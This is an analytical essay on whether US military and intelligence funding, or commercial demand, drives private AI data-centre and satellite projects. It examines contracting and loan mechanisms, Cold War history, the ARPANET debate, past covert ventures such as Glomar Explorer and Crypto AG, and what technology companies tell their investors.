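# Defence money as a motive for private AI and space projects

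## How defence money reaches private AI and space companies

In the United States, private companies are spending very large sums on AI data centres, satellite networks and rockets, which they present to investors as commercial ventures. Many of these companies also hold contracts with intelligence agencies or the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War). Some observers conclude that the projects exist mainly for military reasons. Testing that conclusion requires some knowledge of how the money reaches the companies. A company that sells the Air Force a service it already offers to everyone differs from one that borrows from the Pentagon to build a factory, and both differ from a company in which the government holds shares.

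Much of the argument depends on a few projects. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, sells internet access through Starlink, a network of satellites in low orbit that had nearly 8,000 satellites by mid-2025. Starshield is a network that SpaceX adapted from Starlink for government customers. Its uses include target tracking, reconnaissance and early warning of missiles, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions*. Golden Dome is a planned missile defence system for the US homeland. President Trump announced in May 2025 that it would cost $175 billion and take three years to build. The plan includes satellites to detect and track missiles, and interceptors in orbit to hit them within minutes of launch.

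### Purchases and development money

In the simplest arrangement, the Pentagon buys a finished service. The company builds the rocket or satellites with its own and its investors' money, and the Pentagon then pays for launches, bandwidth or images much as another customer would. According to *The Golden Dome as a Service*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the US military buys all of its space launches as a commercial service, has bought satellite communications from commercial operators since the 1960s, and has more recently started buying satellite imagery and data on objects in orbit.

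This channel leaves most of the risk with the company. US law does not let the military sign a commercial contract for a service that is not yet on sale, so the company has to finish development before the government can promise to buy anything. That can take years. SpaceX announced its work on Starlink in January 2015 and began a trial service in July 2020. The buyer can also set security and reliability terms in the contract. A company that serves the military may also be attacked, since China and Russia have both made clear that they regard commercial satellites supporting US defence missions as legitimate targets.

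Under the US National Space Policy of 2020, a service is commercial if a private firm bears a reasonable portion of the investment risk, works under ordinary market incentives and has the legal capacity to sell to non-government customers, even if it has none. A firm could sell missile tracking only to the Pentagon and still officially run a commercial service, so the label is weak evidence about whom a project serves.

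The government can pay by milestones to develop a product that does not exist yet. The two sides agree on a list of results, such as a completed design, a successful engine test and a satellite working in orbit, and on a payment for each. The company is paid when it demonstrates the result. Until then it has to find the cash elsewhere, and under a fixed price it also covers any overrun. Pentagon policy as a whole now leans towards making companies bear such costs. In *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026), MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, interprets the recent directives as all pushing for the commercial sector to bear as much as possible of the cost of developing and testing new technology.

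Young firms often first deal with the Pentagon through small-business research awards. Federal agencies with large budgets for outside research must set aside 3.2% of that money for the Small Business Innovation Research programme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025), an applicant must be a for-profit firm with fewer than 500 employees, be majority-owned by US citizens or permanent residents, and disclose a long list of foreign ties. The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) puts the Pentagon's average first award at $150,000, for a year's feasibility study, and its typical second award at $1 million over two years. After that the programme pays nothing, and the firm has to find a buyer or an investor.

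Congress let the programme lapse in September 2025 and renewed it in April 2026, adding awards of up to $30 million for firms stuck between prototype and production. Fox Rothschild (2026), a law firm, lists the conditions. Agencies may pay the award in parts as the firm meets development or production milestones. The firm must match it dollar for dollar with newly raised money. For a Pentagon award, at least a fifth of the match must come from other Pentagon budgets, and a senior acquisition official must commit to including the technology in the department's spending plans. These conditions encourage firms to develop military products. An older rule has the opposite effect. Under the 2022 renewal, the National Academies explain, firms with very many awards had to show a minimum of sales or investment, and federally funded sales did not count. Companies as large as SpaceX or Microsoft are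 far too big to apply.

Companies of any size can also use an "other transaction agreement". Ordinary federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, and suppliers new to government complain about the special accounting systems it requires, its slowness and its treatment of their intellectual property. Other transaction agreements are not covered by the regulation, so the two sides negotiate terms from scratch. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, puts the Pentagon's commitments through these agreements at more than $18 billion in fiscal year 2024, compared with $1.8 billion eight years earlier.

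A prototype agreement must meet one of four legal conditions: a "nontraditional" defence contractor or a non-profit research institution takes part, all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors, industry shares the cost, or a senior official finds exceptional circumstances. The "nontraditional" category is broad, and GAO's list of the largest recipients includes Microsoft in it. A company that wins a prototype agreement in competition and completes it can then receive the production order without competing again, so a modest agreement may be worth far more than its face value. Half of the prototype money from 2021 to 2024 went through consortia, and the federal database sometimes lists the consortium's manager instead of the firm that did the work, so a company's defence income may be higher than public records show.

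### Loans, shares and In-Q-Tel

The Pentagon also finances companies without buying anything from them. Its Office of Strategic Capital, set up in December 2022, lends to companies and investment funds in 34 fields of technology that Congress has listed in law, including space launch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Strategic Capital* (2026), the office must consider how far an investment serves US national security or economic interests, how creditworthy it is, and how likely the loan is to speed up the result. The last test depends on what would have happened without the loan, and applicants have a strong incentive to say that the loan would make a difference.

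Congress has to set aside only the expected cost to taxpayers of the Office of Strategic Capital's loans, so a small appropriation supports much more lending. For 2026, $97.8 million supports up to $4.4 billion of loans and guarantees, and a 2025 law added $1 billion to support up to $100 billion more. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Office Of Strategic Capital Expanding* reports that David Lorch, the office's director, put its total authority at over $210 billion and said it mainly targets loans of $1 billion to $5 billion each.

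The company takes on debt, but on easy terms. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon requests more than $20B for strategic capital loan program in 2027* (2026) mentions long repayment periods and deferred payment. Raising private money is often the harder requirement. In November 2026 the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital announced a $150 million loan to LeoLabs, which tracks objects in orbit by radar. Co-investment matches the loan dollar for dollar, and LeoLabs must still meet financial, legal and technical requirements before the deal closes, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital Signs $150 Million Conditional Loan With LeoLabs* (2026). In March, Fortune (2026) described a similar loan of up to $150 million to a venture fund, which has nothing to repay for ten years but must raise another $120 million from private investors.

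Since January 2025 the government has also been buying shares in companies. *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, a Council on Foreign Relations tracker, counts $26.7 billion across thirty announced deals. Seven are the Pentagon's, but the best-known holding is the Commerce Department's 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. Companies do not have to repay this money, but their existing owners give up part of the firm, and the Congressional Research Service lists undue influence over a firm's decisions among the possible drawbacks. Shares held by a civilian department can still come with military conditions. Fortune (2026) reported in July that roughly a third of the government's Intel shares are in escrow until Intel meets milestones in a Pentagon chip programme.

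The legal basis for the Pentagon's own stakes in private companies is shaky. In *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s Equity Stakes*, Press (2026) argues that the department has never stated a legal basis for them and that the likely justifications fail. In *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*, Williams (2026) reported on a Senate panel's plan to limit the stakes and create an oversight board. Companies in which the department takes a stake therefore face some uncertainty about the rules.

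In-Q-Tel works on a much smaller scale. The CIA set it up in 1999 as an independent non-profit fund to find start-ups useful to the intelligence agencies. *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (German, 2025) puts its public funding at around $100 million a year. In-Q-Tel says it usually signs development agreements worth $500,000 to $3 million. The start-up adapts its product to the agencies' needs, and In-Q-Tel takes a small stake and a board observer seat. *Public-private Partnership Mission Investing In Medical Technology* (Rubinson, 2026), a slide deck by one of its vice-presidents, gives a higher limit of $5 million.

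A start-up seeking money from In-Q-Tel first has to pass a technical examination; one chief executive recalled two or three months of questions from a roomful of PhDs. The start-up then tests its product with agency staff. In-Q-Tel also wants the product to have a market outside government, though a modest one will do. The fund's early investments include Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military and intelligence agencies, and the weapons maker Anduril. The fund says that commercial investors usually put in about $40 for every dollar of its own. That may well be true, but those investors might have invested anyway.

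### Ceiling, obligation and revenue

Press reports on defence contracts tend to lead with the largest number available, usually the contract ceiling, which is the most the government may spend. An obligation is money the government has legally committed to pay. Obligations usually arrive in instalments, because Congress grants much of the money year by year and the Antideficiency Act bars agencies from spending money they do not have. Revenue is what the company has earned by delivering something, and is the figure in its accounts.

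Northlight, an invented company, sells radar images from its satellites. The Space Force signs a five-year contract with Northlight worth up to $500 million, and newspapers report a $500 million deal. The Space Force obligates $40 million on the day of signing, when Northlight's revenue from the contract is still zero. Over the first year, Northlight delivers images worth $25 million.

| End of year | Ceiling ($m) | Obligated so far ($m) | Revenue so far ($m) |
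|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 40 | 25 |
| 2 | 500 | 100 | 80 |
| 3 | 500 | 150 | 140 |
| 4 | 500 | 180 | 175 |
| 5 | 500 | 180 | 180 |

In the fourth year, the Space Force begins to move its orders to a cheaper supplier. Northlight receives $180 million of the contract's $500 million ceiling, and the remaining $320 million is never spent.

The government can end up committing far less money than an agreement's ceiling allows. The Army's agreement with Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets had a ceiling of $21.9 billion, but the programme ran into technical trouble and the Army cut it back. The Army had obligated about $1.4 billion as of April 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office.

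Loans and shareholdings do not fit this scheme well. A conditional loan commitment, such as the one to LeoLabs, resembles a ceiling until the company meets the conditions. Even then the money is debt and never counts as revenue, so a comparison of defence revenue with total revenue leaves it out. The $175 billion for Golden Dome is less firm than any of these figures because it is an announced price for a whole programme and does not commit the government to pay any particular recipient.

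### Four questions in one phrase

The phrase "funded mainly for military reasons" is ambiguous even when all the figures are known. It may mean that the military, as a customer or funder, supplies the largest share of a project's money. That share can be calculated if the accounts are public. SpaceX's accounts became public in May 2026, when the company filed its prospectus, the legal document in which a company describes its business and risks before selling shares to the public. Starlink was the largest source of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026), while US government agencies, including NASA, accounted for a fifth.

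Someone else may mean that defence is a decisive payer, one without whose money the project would not go ahead, however small its share. Accounts cannot show whether that is true. Peter Hadrovic, chief executive of the company that makes the Molar Mic, a tiny radio that fits over a back tooth, told German: "There's no way the Molar Mic exists, but for In-Q-Tel." In-Q-Tel invests small sums, so if Hadrovic is right, a small sum was decisive. He is grateful to In-Q-Tel, though, so he is not a neutral witness.

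The phrase can also describe what the decision-makers want. A founder may want profit or a stronger US military, while the directors and lenders may want something else. Or it can describe the project's design, meaning what its orbits, sensors and encryption equip it to do. Many projects have dual-use designs, which are useful to both civilian and military customers. In 2003 In-Q-Tel invested in a mapping company called Keyhole, and within weeks a Pentagon mapping agency was using its software to support US troops in Iraq. Two years later, Keyhole's new owner released a commercial version to the public as Google Earth.

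A project's largest payer, its decisive payers, its founder's aims and its design can point to different motives. Suppose Northlight plans a second satellite network at a cost of $1 billion. A group of banks will supply $600 million, shipping insurers $250 million, and the Space Force $150 million through an advance order. The banks are the largest payer, but the Space Force is a decisive one because the banks will lend only if it signs. The founder's aims are civilian: to catch illegal fishing and get rich. The satellites are dual-use, with a radar that suits every customer and an encrypted link that only the military needs. If the banks were instead willing to lend their $600 million and cover the missing $150 million without the Space Force, it would no longer be a decisive payer, even though it would pay the same amount for the same satellites.

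## The view that military demand is the main driver

Most of the writers who see military demand as the main force behind private technology are critics of the Pentagon. Much of their work draws on a theory that Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy, two American Marxist economists, set out in *Monopoly Capital*, published in 1966 during the Vietnam War. They argued that the United States had once managed with a small military but now needed a huge one because American capitalism depended on it. Later writers have applied similar reasoning to computers, satellites and AI.

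### Arms as an outlet for surplus

Baran and Sweezy started from the "economic surplus", the difference between what a society produces and what producing it costs. Large companies that dominate their markets keep prices up while their costs fall, so the surplus grows. If nobody spends or invests it, factories stand idle and the economy stagnates. Company owners cannot consume or invest all of it, and advertising absorbs only part of the rest. The government could spend more on housing or hospitals, but business interests block civilian programmes beyond a certain size, while weapons meet much less resistance. As Foreign Policy In Focus recounts, Baran and Sweezy asked what the government could spend enough on to prevent stagnation, and answered: "On arms, more arms, and ever more arms."

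Foster and McChesney (2014), in *Surveillance Capitalism*, updated the theory. They noted that civilian government spending, leaving out payments such as pensions, was 14.5% of output in 1938–39 and still only 14% in 2013. They also found officials who reasoned much as the theory predicts. NSC-68, the secret 1950 report that set out US strategy for the Cold War, called for military spending to more than triple. Its main drafter had consulted a White House economist, Leon Keyserling, and the report predicted an economic decline unless the government spent more. By 1957 the military budget was 10% of GDP and hard to cut. Charles Wilson, Eisenhower's first defence secretary, told Congress that "so many Americans are getting a vested interest in it", citing California's aircraft industry as an example.

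This is decent evidence that officials knew arms spending would prop up the economy, but weaker evidence that they spent the money for that reason. Foster and McChesney themselves say that NSC-68 gave Cold War reasons first and economic ones second. Baran and Sweezy similarly traced the military machine first to the defence of an American empire and treated its support for demand as an additional benefit, according to Monthly Review's *June 2023 (Volume 75, Number 2)* (2023), an editors' note on their book. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected that they allowed no causes of social evil outside economic relations, which seems fair given how quickly they dismiss the Soviet threat.

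The theory also doesn't directly explain why a particular company builds a data centre. Baran and Sweezy were explaining the size of the Pentagon's budget, and a company can take advantage of that budget, ignore it, or sell to the Pentagon as a sideline. Military spending is also a smaller share of the economy than when they wrote. It was about 3% of GDP in 2024, under a third of its 1957 share.

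The idea of surplus capital can also support a commercial explanation. Investors with more capital than they can profitably use may put it into AI whether or not the military buys anything. Foster and McChesney argue that from the 1970s financial speculation joined advertising and arms as a third outlet for surplus capital, and that it characterised the Reagan era even more than the warfare state did. For 2005–2007 they cite estimates of about $1 trillion a year each for marketing and the military, and about $2.5 trillion for finance, insurance and property.

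### The ARPANET argument

The best-known historical argument concerns the internet. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) to fund ambitious research. In the early 1960s its director, Jack Ruina, bought a large computer from the Air Force to study military command and control, and hired J.C.R. Licklider, a behavioural scientist from MIT, to run the work. Licklider gave contracts to leading computer scientists at universities and encouraged them to think about connecting their machines. The result was the ARPANET, which the internet grew from.

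In *Surveillance Valley*, the investigative journalist Levine (2018) traces ARPA's computer network to counterinsurgency in Vietnam, a much stronger claim than that the Pentagon paid for it. An intelligence officer named William Godel wanted to use computers to understand insurgents' motives and anticipate their movements, and on Levine's account this idea drove ARPA's work on networks. Levine also argues that the same military objectives are still central to Silicon Valley.

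In April 2018 Eric Gade, who was reviewing Levine's book, put its main evidence to a mailing list of people who had worked on the early internet. Godel had approved the first study of computer networking and paid for it from the Vietnam budget. The Cambridge Project at MIT, which Levine describes as a counterinsurgency tool, held data that anyone with an ARPANET connection could reach. And in the 1970s an NBC reporter, Ford Rowan, found evidence that Army files on anti-war protesters had been sent over the network. Foster and McChesney also use the Army files. They quote a report that the Army sent the files to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, in about January 1972, over two years after the Army was supposed to have destroyed them.

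Vint Cerf, who worked on the ARPANET from 1968 and later helped design the internet's basic protocols, rejected the thesis. In *Yasha Levine's Surveillance Valley*, Cerf (2018) wrote that the network's purpose was resource sharing, letting researchers at one site use computers at another. He said that confusing the development of a general-purpose network with the projects that later used it was a distortion, and that he had never heard the network's developers mention the Cambridge Project. Fidelman (2018), an engineer at BBN, the firm that built the network's switching computers, recalled in the same thread that the people in charge largely opposed using the network for military applications. Military staff at the research sites kept using its email because it worked.

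The payment from the Vietnam budget may have a dull explanation. Bill Ricker, who was not there, made the reasonable guess that Licklider had overspent while Godel's programme had money left, and that an official moved funds from one to the other because unspent money might mean a smaller budget next year. Ricker also doubted that either man expected the network to help researchers in Saigon, since he thought the necessary cables and satellite links were decades away. Other details in the thread weaken the engineers' case. Cerf, correcting Ricker, recalled a satellite link, from about 1973, to a Norwegian seismic station used to detect underground nuclear tests, and an encryption device that let the network carry messages classified up to at least top secret.

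Cerf was defending his life's work and by then worked for Google, so his testimony is not impartial. Still, it is consistent with the project being unclassified, which RealClearBooks' *The Internet Was Never Intended to Spy On Us* (2019) stresses. An agency that meant to build a secret surveillance tool is unlikely to have let university departments develop it in the open. If the reports are right, the Army files show that officials misused the network once it existed, but not why ARPA built it.

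ARPA was the largest funder, and its money was decisive because no company was offering to build such a network in the 1960s. To that extent, the internet does have military origins. But in the 1980s the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, paid to connect universities in general. In 1995 private internet providers took over the backbone, and the companies that later grew rich on the internet did so mostly by selling advertisements, goods and software. A company that builds a data centre today uses technology descended from the ARPANET even if it has no military customers.

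Levine's claim about the present would need current evidence, and some of that evidence points to a long break between Silicon Valley and Washington. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes serious distrust between them. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen complained in 2025 that plenty of people in Washington had made a point of hating the industry for 20 years. As late as October 2024, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, published a case for bringing technology and defence back together, which implies that they had separated.

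The AI companies' motives are harder to judge. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all opposed military use of their AI tools at the start of 2024, and that all four had changed course within a year. This somewhat overstates Google's opposition, since in 2022 it was one of four companies to win a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In November 2024 Anthropic agreed with Palantir and Amazon to supply its models to US defence and intelligence agencies, and the next month OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril. Microsoft had committed billions of dollars to OpenAI by January 2023, when OpenAI's published policy still prohibited military use of its models, so defence sales are unlikely to have been the main reason for that investment. They may be a larger part of the reason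 for investments made since.

### Prices that civilians refuse

A better argument for military demand is that military buyers may not be able to wait for new technology to improve. It tends to be expensive and unreliable at first, so most civilian customers will wait. But if a lighter guidance computer gives a missile a longer range, the Air Force will pay a price that would be absurd for an office machine. Those sales let the maker expand production and learn to make the product more cheaply, and eventually the price falls far enough for civilians to buy it.

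The integrated circuit, the ancestor of today's computer chips, followed this path closely. The economist John Tilton published the figures in a 1971 study of the semiconductor industry:

| Year | Average price of a circuit | Share bought for defence and space |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | 100% |
| 1964 | $18.50 | 85% |
| 1966 | $5.05 | 53% |
| 1968 | $2.33 | 37% |

Almost nobody except the armed forces and the space programme would pay $50 for a circuit. Without them the industry would probably have developed later, and perhaps much more slowly. According to Foster and McChesney, the military and the closely related space industry accounted for 56.2% of all electronics sales in 1962.

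The same table shows that such a figure soon goes out of date. The defence and space share of circuit sales fell by almost two-thirds in six years because civilian sales grew much faster. A writer who looked only at 1962 would conclude that chips were a military product, while someone who used only a much later year might miss how the industry began.

The price argument therefore applies only to products that civilians currently refuse to buy at the asking price. It is hard to apply to AI chips, which descend from the graphics processors that Nvidia sold to people who played video games, so civilians were the early customers who paid for improvements. Spacecraft that track missiles are a better candidate, since few civilians want missile tracking at any price. But the argument then covers only those particular satellites, not every network that a satellite company owns.

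### Secret budgets and shared staff

Holders of this view also say, with some justification, that outsiders cannot see most of the money. In fiscal year 2024 the US government spent $106.3 billion on its two main intelligence programmes. It publishes little more than the totals, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that reached technology companies, or which ones.

Secrecy can also protect a programme that the public has rejected. In 2003 Congress cut off funds for Total Information Awareness, a DARPA programme to collect and analyse vast numbers of electronic records. Foster and McChesney, relying partly on the political scientist Chalmers Johnson, say that the NSA continued the work through private contractors such as Booz Allen Hamilton, where Congress had less oversight. Their argument is about surveillance and seems largely right. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a Booz Allen employee, leaked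 documents revealing programmes that the companies and the government had kept from the public.

The amounts are weaker evidence of why a company exists. AT&T sold telephone records to the CIA for more than $10 million a year, less than a hundredth of 1% of its 2013 revenue of almost $129 billion. The NSA paid the security firm RSA $10 million to promote a flawed encryption method. These payments may have greatly harmed privacy, but they bought access to businesses that already had customers. The CIA wanted AT&T's records because so many ordinary people used its telephones.

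An argument from secrecy can also be made to fit any result. If a researcher finds defence money, that is taken as confirmation, and if the researcher finds none, the money is assumed to be classified. Ricker wrote with some irony of the ARPANET rumours that in such matters "lack of evidence is inconclusive", which applies to believers as much as to sceptics. At least for companies that publish audited accounts, total revenue sets an upper limit on what secret customers can be paying.

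In a 2024 paper for Brown University's Costs of War project, the anthropologist Roberto González used public contracts to estimate that the five largest military and intelligence contracts with major technology firms between 2018 and 2022 were worth at least $53 billion combined. That is a large sum even for these companies, but it is a total of contract ceilings, and the Army committed only a small fraction of the ceiling in its headset agreement with Microsoft.

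People also move between defence agencies and private companies. Neil McElroy left Procter & Gamble, the soap company, to become defence secretary in 1957, proposed ARPA, and returned to the company in 1959. ARPA's first director came from General Electric. Mike McConnell ran the NSA, joined Booz Allen, left to become director of national intelligence, and then returned to Booz Allen. Regina Dugan went from director of DARPA to Google in 2012, while investigators were examining DARPA contracts with a company Dugan had co-founded. In June 2025 the Army commissioned Sankar and executives from Meta and OpenAI as part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it on technology.

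Such moves give companies contacts and early knowledge of what the military wants, and they give officials a reason to favour a future employer. Whether they change a company's purpose depends on the company. McElroy's years at the Pentagon did not turn Procter & Gamble into an arms maker. Foster and McChesney connect Dugan's move with Google's interest in high-altitude drones that could bring wireless internet to new areas. In that case, a military technology was serving a commercial plan.

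*Welcome to the Era of the AI-Powered War Machine* (Abou-Elias and Hartung, 2026), co-written by William Hartung, who has studied the arms industry for decades, focuses more on what the executives believe. It opens with Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, saying he likes the idea of using a drone to spray drugged urine on hostile analysts, and treats the remark as a sign of an ethos taking hold among Silicon Valley's military suppliers. Karp's enthusiasm for military work is sincere. But Palantir has sold to the intelligence agencies almost from the start and says so proudly. Its interest in military work is not hidden, and it is a poor guide to companies that began by selling books, search advertisements or video-game chips.

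### Ventures that really were covers

The suspicion of a hidden military purpose has some basis, because governments have sometimes invented a civilian purpose for a secret project. The most elaborate publicly known case began in March 1968, when a Soviet submarine, the K-129, sank in the Pacific north-west of Hawaii with nuclear missiles aboard. The Soviet navy failed to find it, but the US Navy located the wreck about five kilometres down, using underwater sound recordings and then a submarine with cameras. In 1969 the CIA began planning to raise it.

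The CIA needed an excuse for a huge ship to stay in one spot for weeks and lower heavy equipment to the seabed, so it chose mining as the cover story. Lumps of manganese ore do lie on the deep ocean floor, and real companies were then studying how to collect them. The billionaire Howard Hughes agreed to pose as the ship's owner. He was famous for secrecy and odd ventures, and his company had no outside shareholders who might ask when the mining would make money.

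A shipyard in Pennsylvania launched the Hughes Glomar Explorer in November 1972. Lockheed, an aircraft and missile maker, built a giant claw for it inside a covered barge to hide the work from satellites. Off the Californian coast, the crew sank the barge beneath the ship and pulled the claw up through doors in the hull. In July 1974 the ship reached the wreck of a Soviet submarine. Soviet vessels came to watch, and their crews saw a ship lowering pipe, as a mining ship would. Part of the claw broke during the lift, and most of the submarine fell back. The Explorer's crew recovered a section of the bow with the bodies of six Soviet sailors.

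The project's cover began to fail in June 1974, shortly before the ship sailed, when thieves broke into a Hughes office in Los Angeles and took a large quantity of papers. Hughes's staff feared that a memo about the project was among them. The CIA told the FBI, which told the local police, and the secret spread. On 7 February 1975 the Los Angeles Times printed a first, partly inaccurate story. The CIA's director, William Colby, persuaded editors to hold back further reports until the columnist Jack Anderson broadcast the story on 18 March. The White House then abandoned a second attempt to recover the rest of the submarine.

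The cover story had lasted a little over two years from the ship's launch, and about five and a half from the start of planning. Neither the ship's design nor Soviet observers had exposed it. In the late 1970s a group of companies led by Lockheed leased the ship and used it to test seabed mining, the work the cover story had described.

The Corona spy satellites had a less convincing cover story. President Eisenhower approved the programme in February 1958 as a joint CIA and Air Force project. Cameras in orbit would photograph the Soviet Union, and each satellite would drop its film to Earth in a capsule. Because the government could not hide the launches, it announced a research programme called Discoverer, with ARPA as its public sponsor. Officials said that Discoverer would test satellite equipment and carry animals into space. One early flight did carry four mice, which died when the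 rocket failed.

The first Discoverer flew in February 1959, and a long run of failures followed. In August 1960 the thirteenth flight returned a capsule containing an American flag, which officials displayed. A week later the fourteenth returned film, which they did not display. The film covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier flights of the U-2 spy plane combined.

Discoverer's public story lost credibility because the flights themselves looked suspicious, not because of a burglary or a single leak. The satellites left from an Air Force base and passed close to the poles, a path that takes a satellite over nearly the whole Earth. Their capsules came back again and again, yet the program published very little science. In early 1962, after three years and 38 flights, the Air Force dropped the Discoverer name and stopped explaining its launches. The government did not officially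 confirm Corona, the secret program behind Discoverer, until it declassified it in February 1995, 36 years after the first launch.

Corona gives only limited support for suspicion of private companies, because the government owned the satellites and disguised one government programme as another. No firm told investors that Discoverer, the cover programme, would earn a profit. Glomar Explorer is a closer precedent, since a private company did claim a commercial purpose, but the CIA was paying and the venture had no customers.

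A company with real customers can still be a cover, as the Swiss firm Crypto AG was. It sold encryption machines to governments around the world. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it in 1970 and rigged many of its machines so that they could read the messages. The firm earned profits for decades. Suspicions surfaced in the 1990s, but the full story came out only in 2020, when journalists obtained internal histories of the operation.

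Three cases are too few to show how often suspicious ventures are covers. Historians know about these three because the secrets came out, and covers that still work are not on any list. Nobody has counted the far larger number of companies that had defence contracts and turned out to be ordinary businesses. Without both numbers, it is impossible to say whether one suspicious venture in five is a cover or one in five thousand.

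The cases are more useful as a guide to what a cover requires. Hughes had no outside investors, and Crypto AG's real owners hid behind a foundation in Liechtenstein. An AI company that borrows billions of dollars from banks and reports to public shareholders has to persuade many more people, most of whom expect a return. A pure cover is therefore unlikely, but a real business could also do secret work. Some observers already suspect this of orbital data centres, proposed groups of satellites that would carry AI chips and do computing in space.

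## The view that commercial demand is the main driver

A simpler explanation is that companies build data centres and satellites because businesses and households will pay to use them, with the armed forces as one buyer among many. Most technology executives say something like this, as do some of the Pentagon's advisers. The view can be right even if defence contracts are large, because a company can take billions from the Pentagon for a service it designed for other customers.

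### How the Pentagon lost its lead in AI

For much of the Cold War, the Pentagon was the only or main customer for the technology it cared about most, such as stealth aircraft and satellite navigation, so it could decide what engineers worked on and who else received the results. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, a doctoral thesis in law, Bowne (2023) argues that AI developed differently. Since the 1980s, he writes, private firms rather than traditional defence contractors have made the advances, mostly for private customers, and the Pentagon has to compete with those customers for access.

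The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of business and university experts that advises the Pentagon, had come to much the same conclusion in 2019. It wrote that neither the Pentagon nor its usual contractors now controlled the advances in computing and AI, or had favoured access to them. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the Pentagon lagged far behind business in adopting AI. People from technology companies sat on both bodies, and their industry stood to gain if the Pentagon bought more from it.

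The spending figures that Bowne collects support the view that commercial demand is the main driver. From the early 1990s, Pentagon research spending grew by about 10% and industry's by 200%. By 2017, several companies in Silicon Valley and China were each spending more on AI research than the US government spent on research in all of mathematics and computer science. In a 2020 study of private investment in AI companies, only 1% of the money went to firms focused on military, public safety and other government work.

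Commercial buyers replaced the military as the main customer for the products around the 1980s, but the military kept paying for science long afterwards. DARPA started a large programme on machine intelligence in 1983, paid for the research that led to Apple's Siri, and held races for driverless cars in 2004 and 2005. The change in customers therefore explains why companies build things now better than it explains where their ideas came from.

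A company that does not depend on the Pentagon can refuse its contracts. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to find objects of military interest in images, and Google did not renew it. Bowne mentions that the government might be able to compel a company to work on AI under the Defense Production Act, but companies could fight such an order in court, and it would alienate the firms the Pentagon hopes to attract. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" lets the state press companies and universities into military work, while the Pentagon has to offer contracts that companies want to sign. By 2022 Google was again willing to sign one.

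The reversal is less complete in space, where governments were the main customers for rockets for decades. The commercial case there depends heavily on Starlink's sales to households, ships and airlines.

### What companies tell investors

One of the two main reasons companies give investors for building so many data centres is that customers want more computing than the companies can supply. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, telling analysts in October 2026, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta that quarter at more than $210 billion. Microsoft lowered its forecast for the year by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, as one would expect if supply were the problem.

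Sales figures are also consistent with this view. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, reports that Google's cloud revenue rose by 103% in a year, and that the unit's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, credited both AI and ordinary cloud services. Microsoft's business customers had signed up for $677 billion of services that it had not yet delivered, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%* (2026). The Pentagon's 2022 cloud contract has a ceiling of $9 billion, about 1.3% of that amount.

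Microsoft said in January 2026 that about 45% of its order book came from OpenAI, in which it owns a large stake. OpenAI must raise the money from its own customers and investors, so much of the recorded demand depends on the success of one young company. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, seems aware of the danger. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that on the October call he scoffed at relying on "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you". He had a plainly civilian aim, to build a broad base of business customers, which he expected to take a decade.

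The companies also use a good deal of the computing themselves. Amazon says that shoppers who use Rufus, its AI shopping assistant, are 60% more likely to complete a purchase, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026). That figure probably overstates Rufus's effect, since shoppers who ask for help are often already about to buy something. Still, Amazon has a reason to invest in AI that doesn't depend on defence money, because it wants to sell more goods.

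The other reason is fear of falling behind rivals. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told analysts that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. If AI replaces the search engine, a search company that waited for proof of demand may lose its main business to a rival that invested earlier. A company with this fear will build before the customers arrive and keep building if its rivals do.

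S&P Global reported in March 2026 that market analysts could not yet connect the spending on AI with appreciable returns. Weak returns do not prove that the data centres have a hidden, non-commercial purpose, because companies often waste money for ordinary commercial reasons. In the late 1990s, for example, telecoms companies overestimated demand and laid far more optical fibre than their customers could use, and several went bankrupt.

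### A difficult main customer

The Pentagon spent nearly $400 billion on contracts in fiscal year 2019, more than any other single buyer in the world, but it makes demands that no other customer makes. According to Bowne, a seller may have to certify who owns the company and where parts of its supply chain are, obtain an outside certificate of its cybersecurity, and train its staff to recognise human trafficking. The contract itself falls under laws that apply to no other buyer. Each rule has a reason, but together they require a staff of specialists that a software company would not otherwise employ.

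Bowne surveyed 111 people at AI firms and asked them to compare the Pentagon with commercial customers.

| Statement | Agreed at least somewhat | Disagreed at least somewhat |
|---|---|---|
| Competing for a Pentagon contract takes more time and is harder | 88% | 4% |
| Performing a Pentagon contract costs more | 79% | 5% |
| Performing a Pentagon contract is harder | 66% | 8% |
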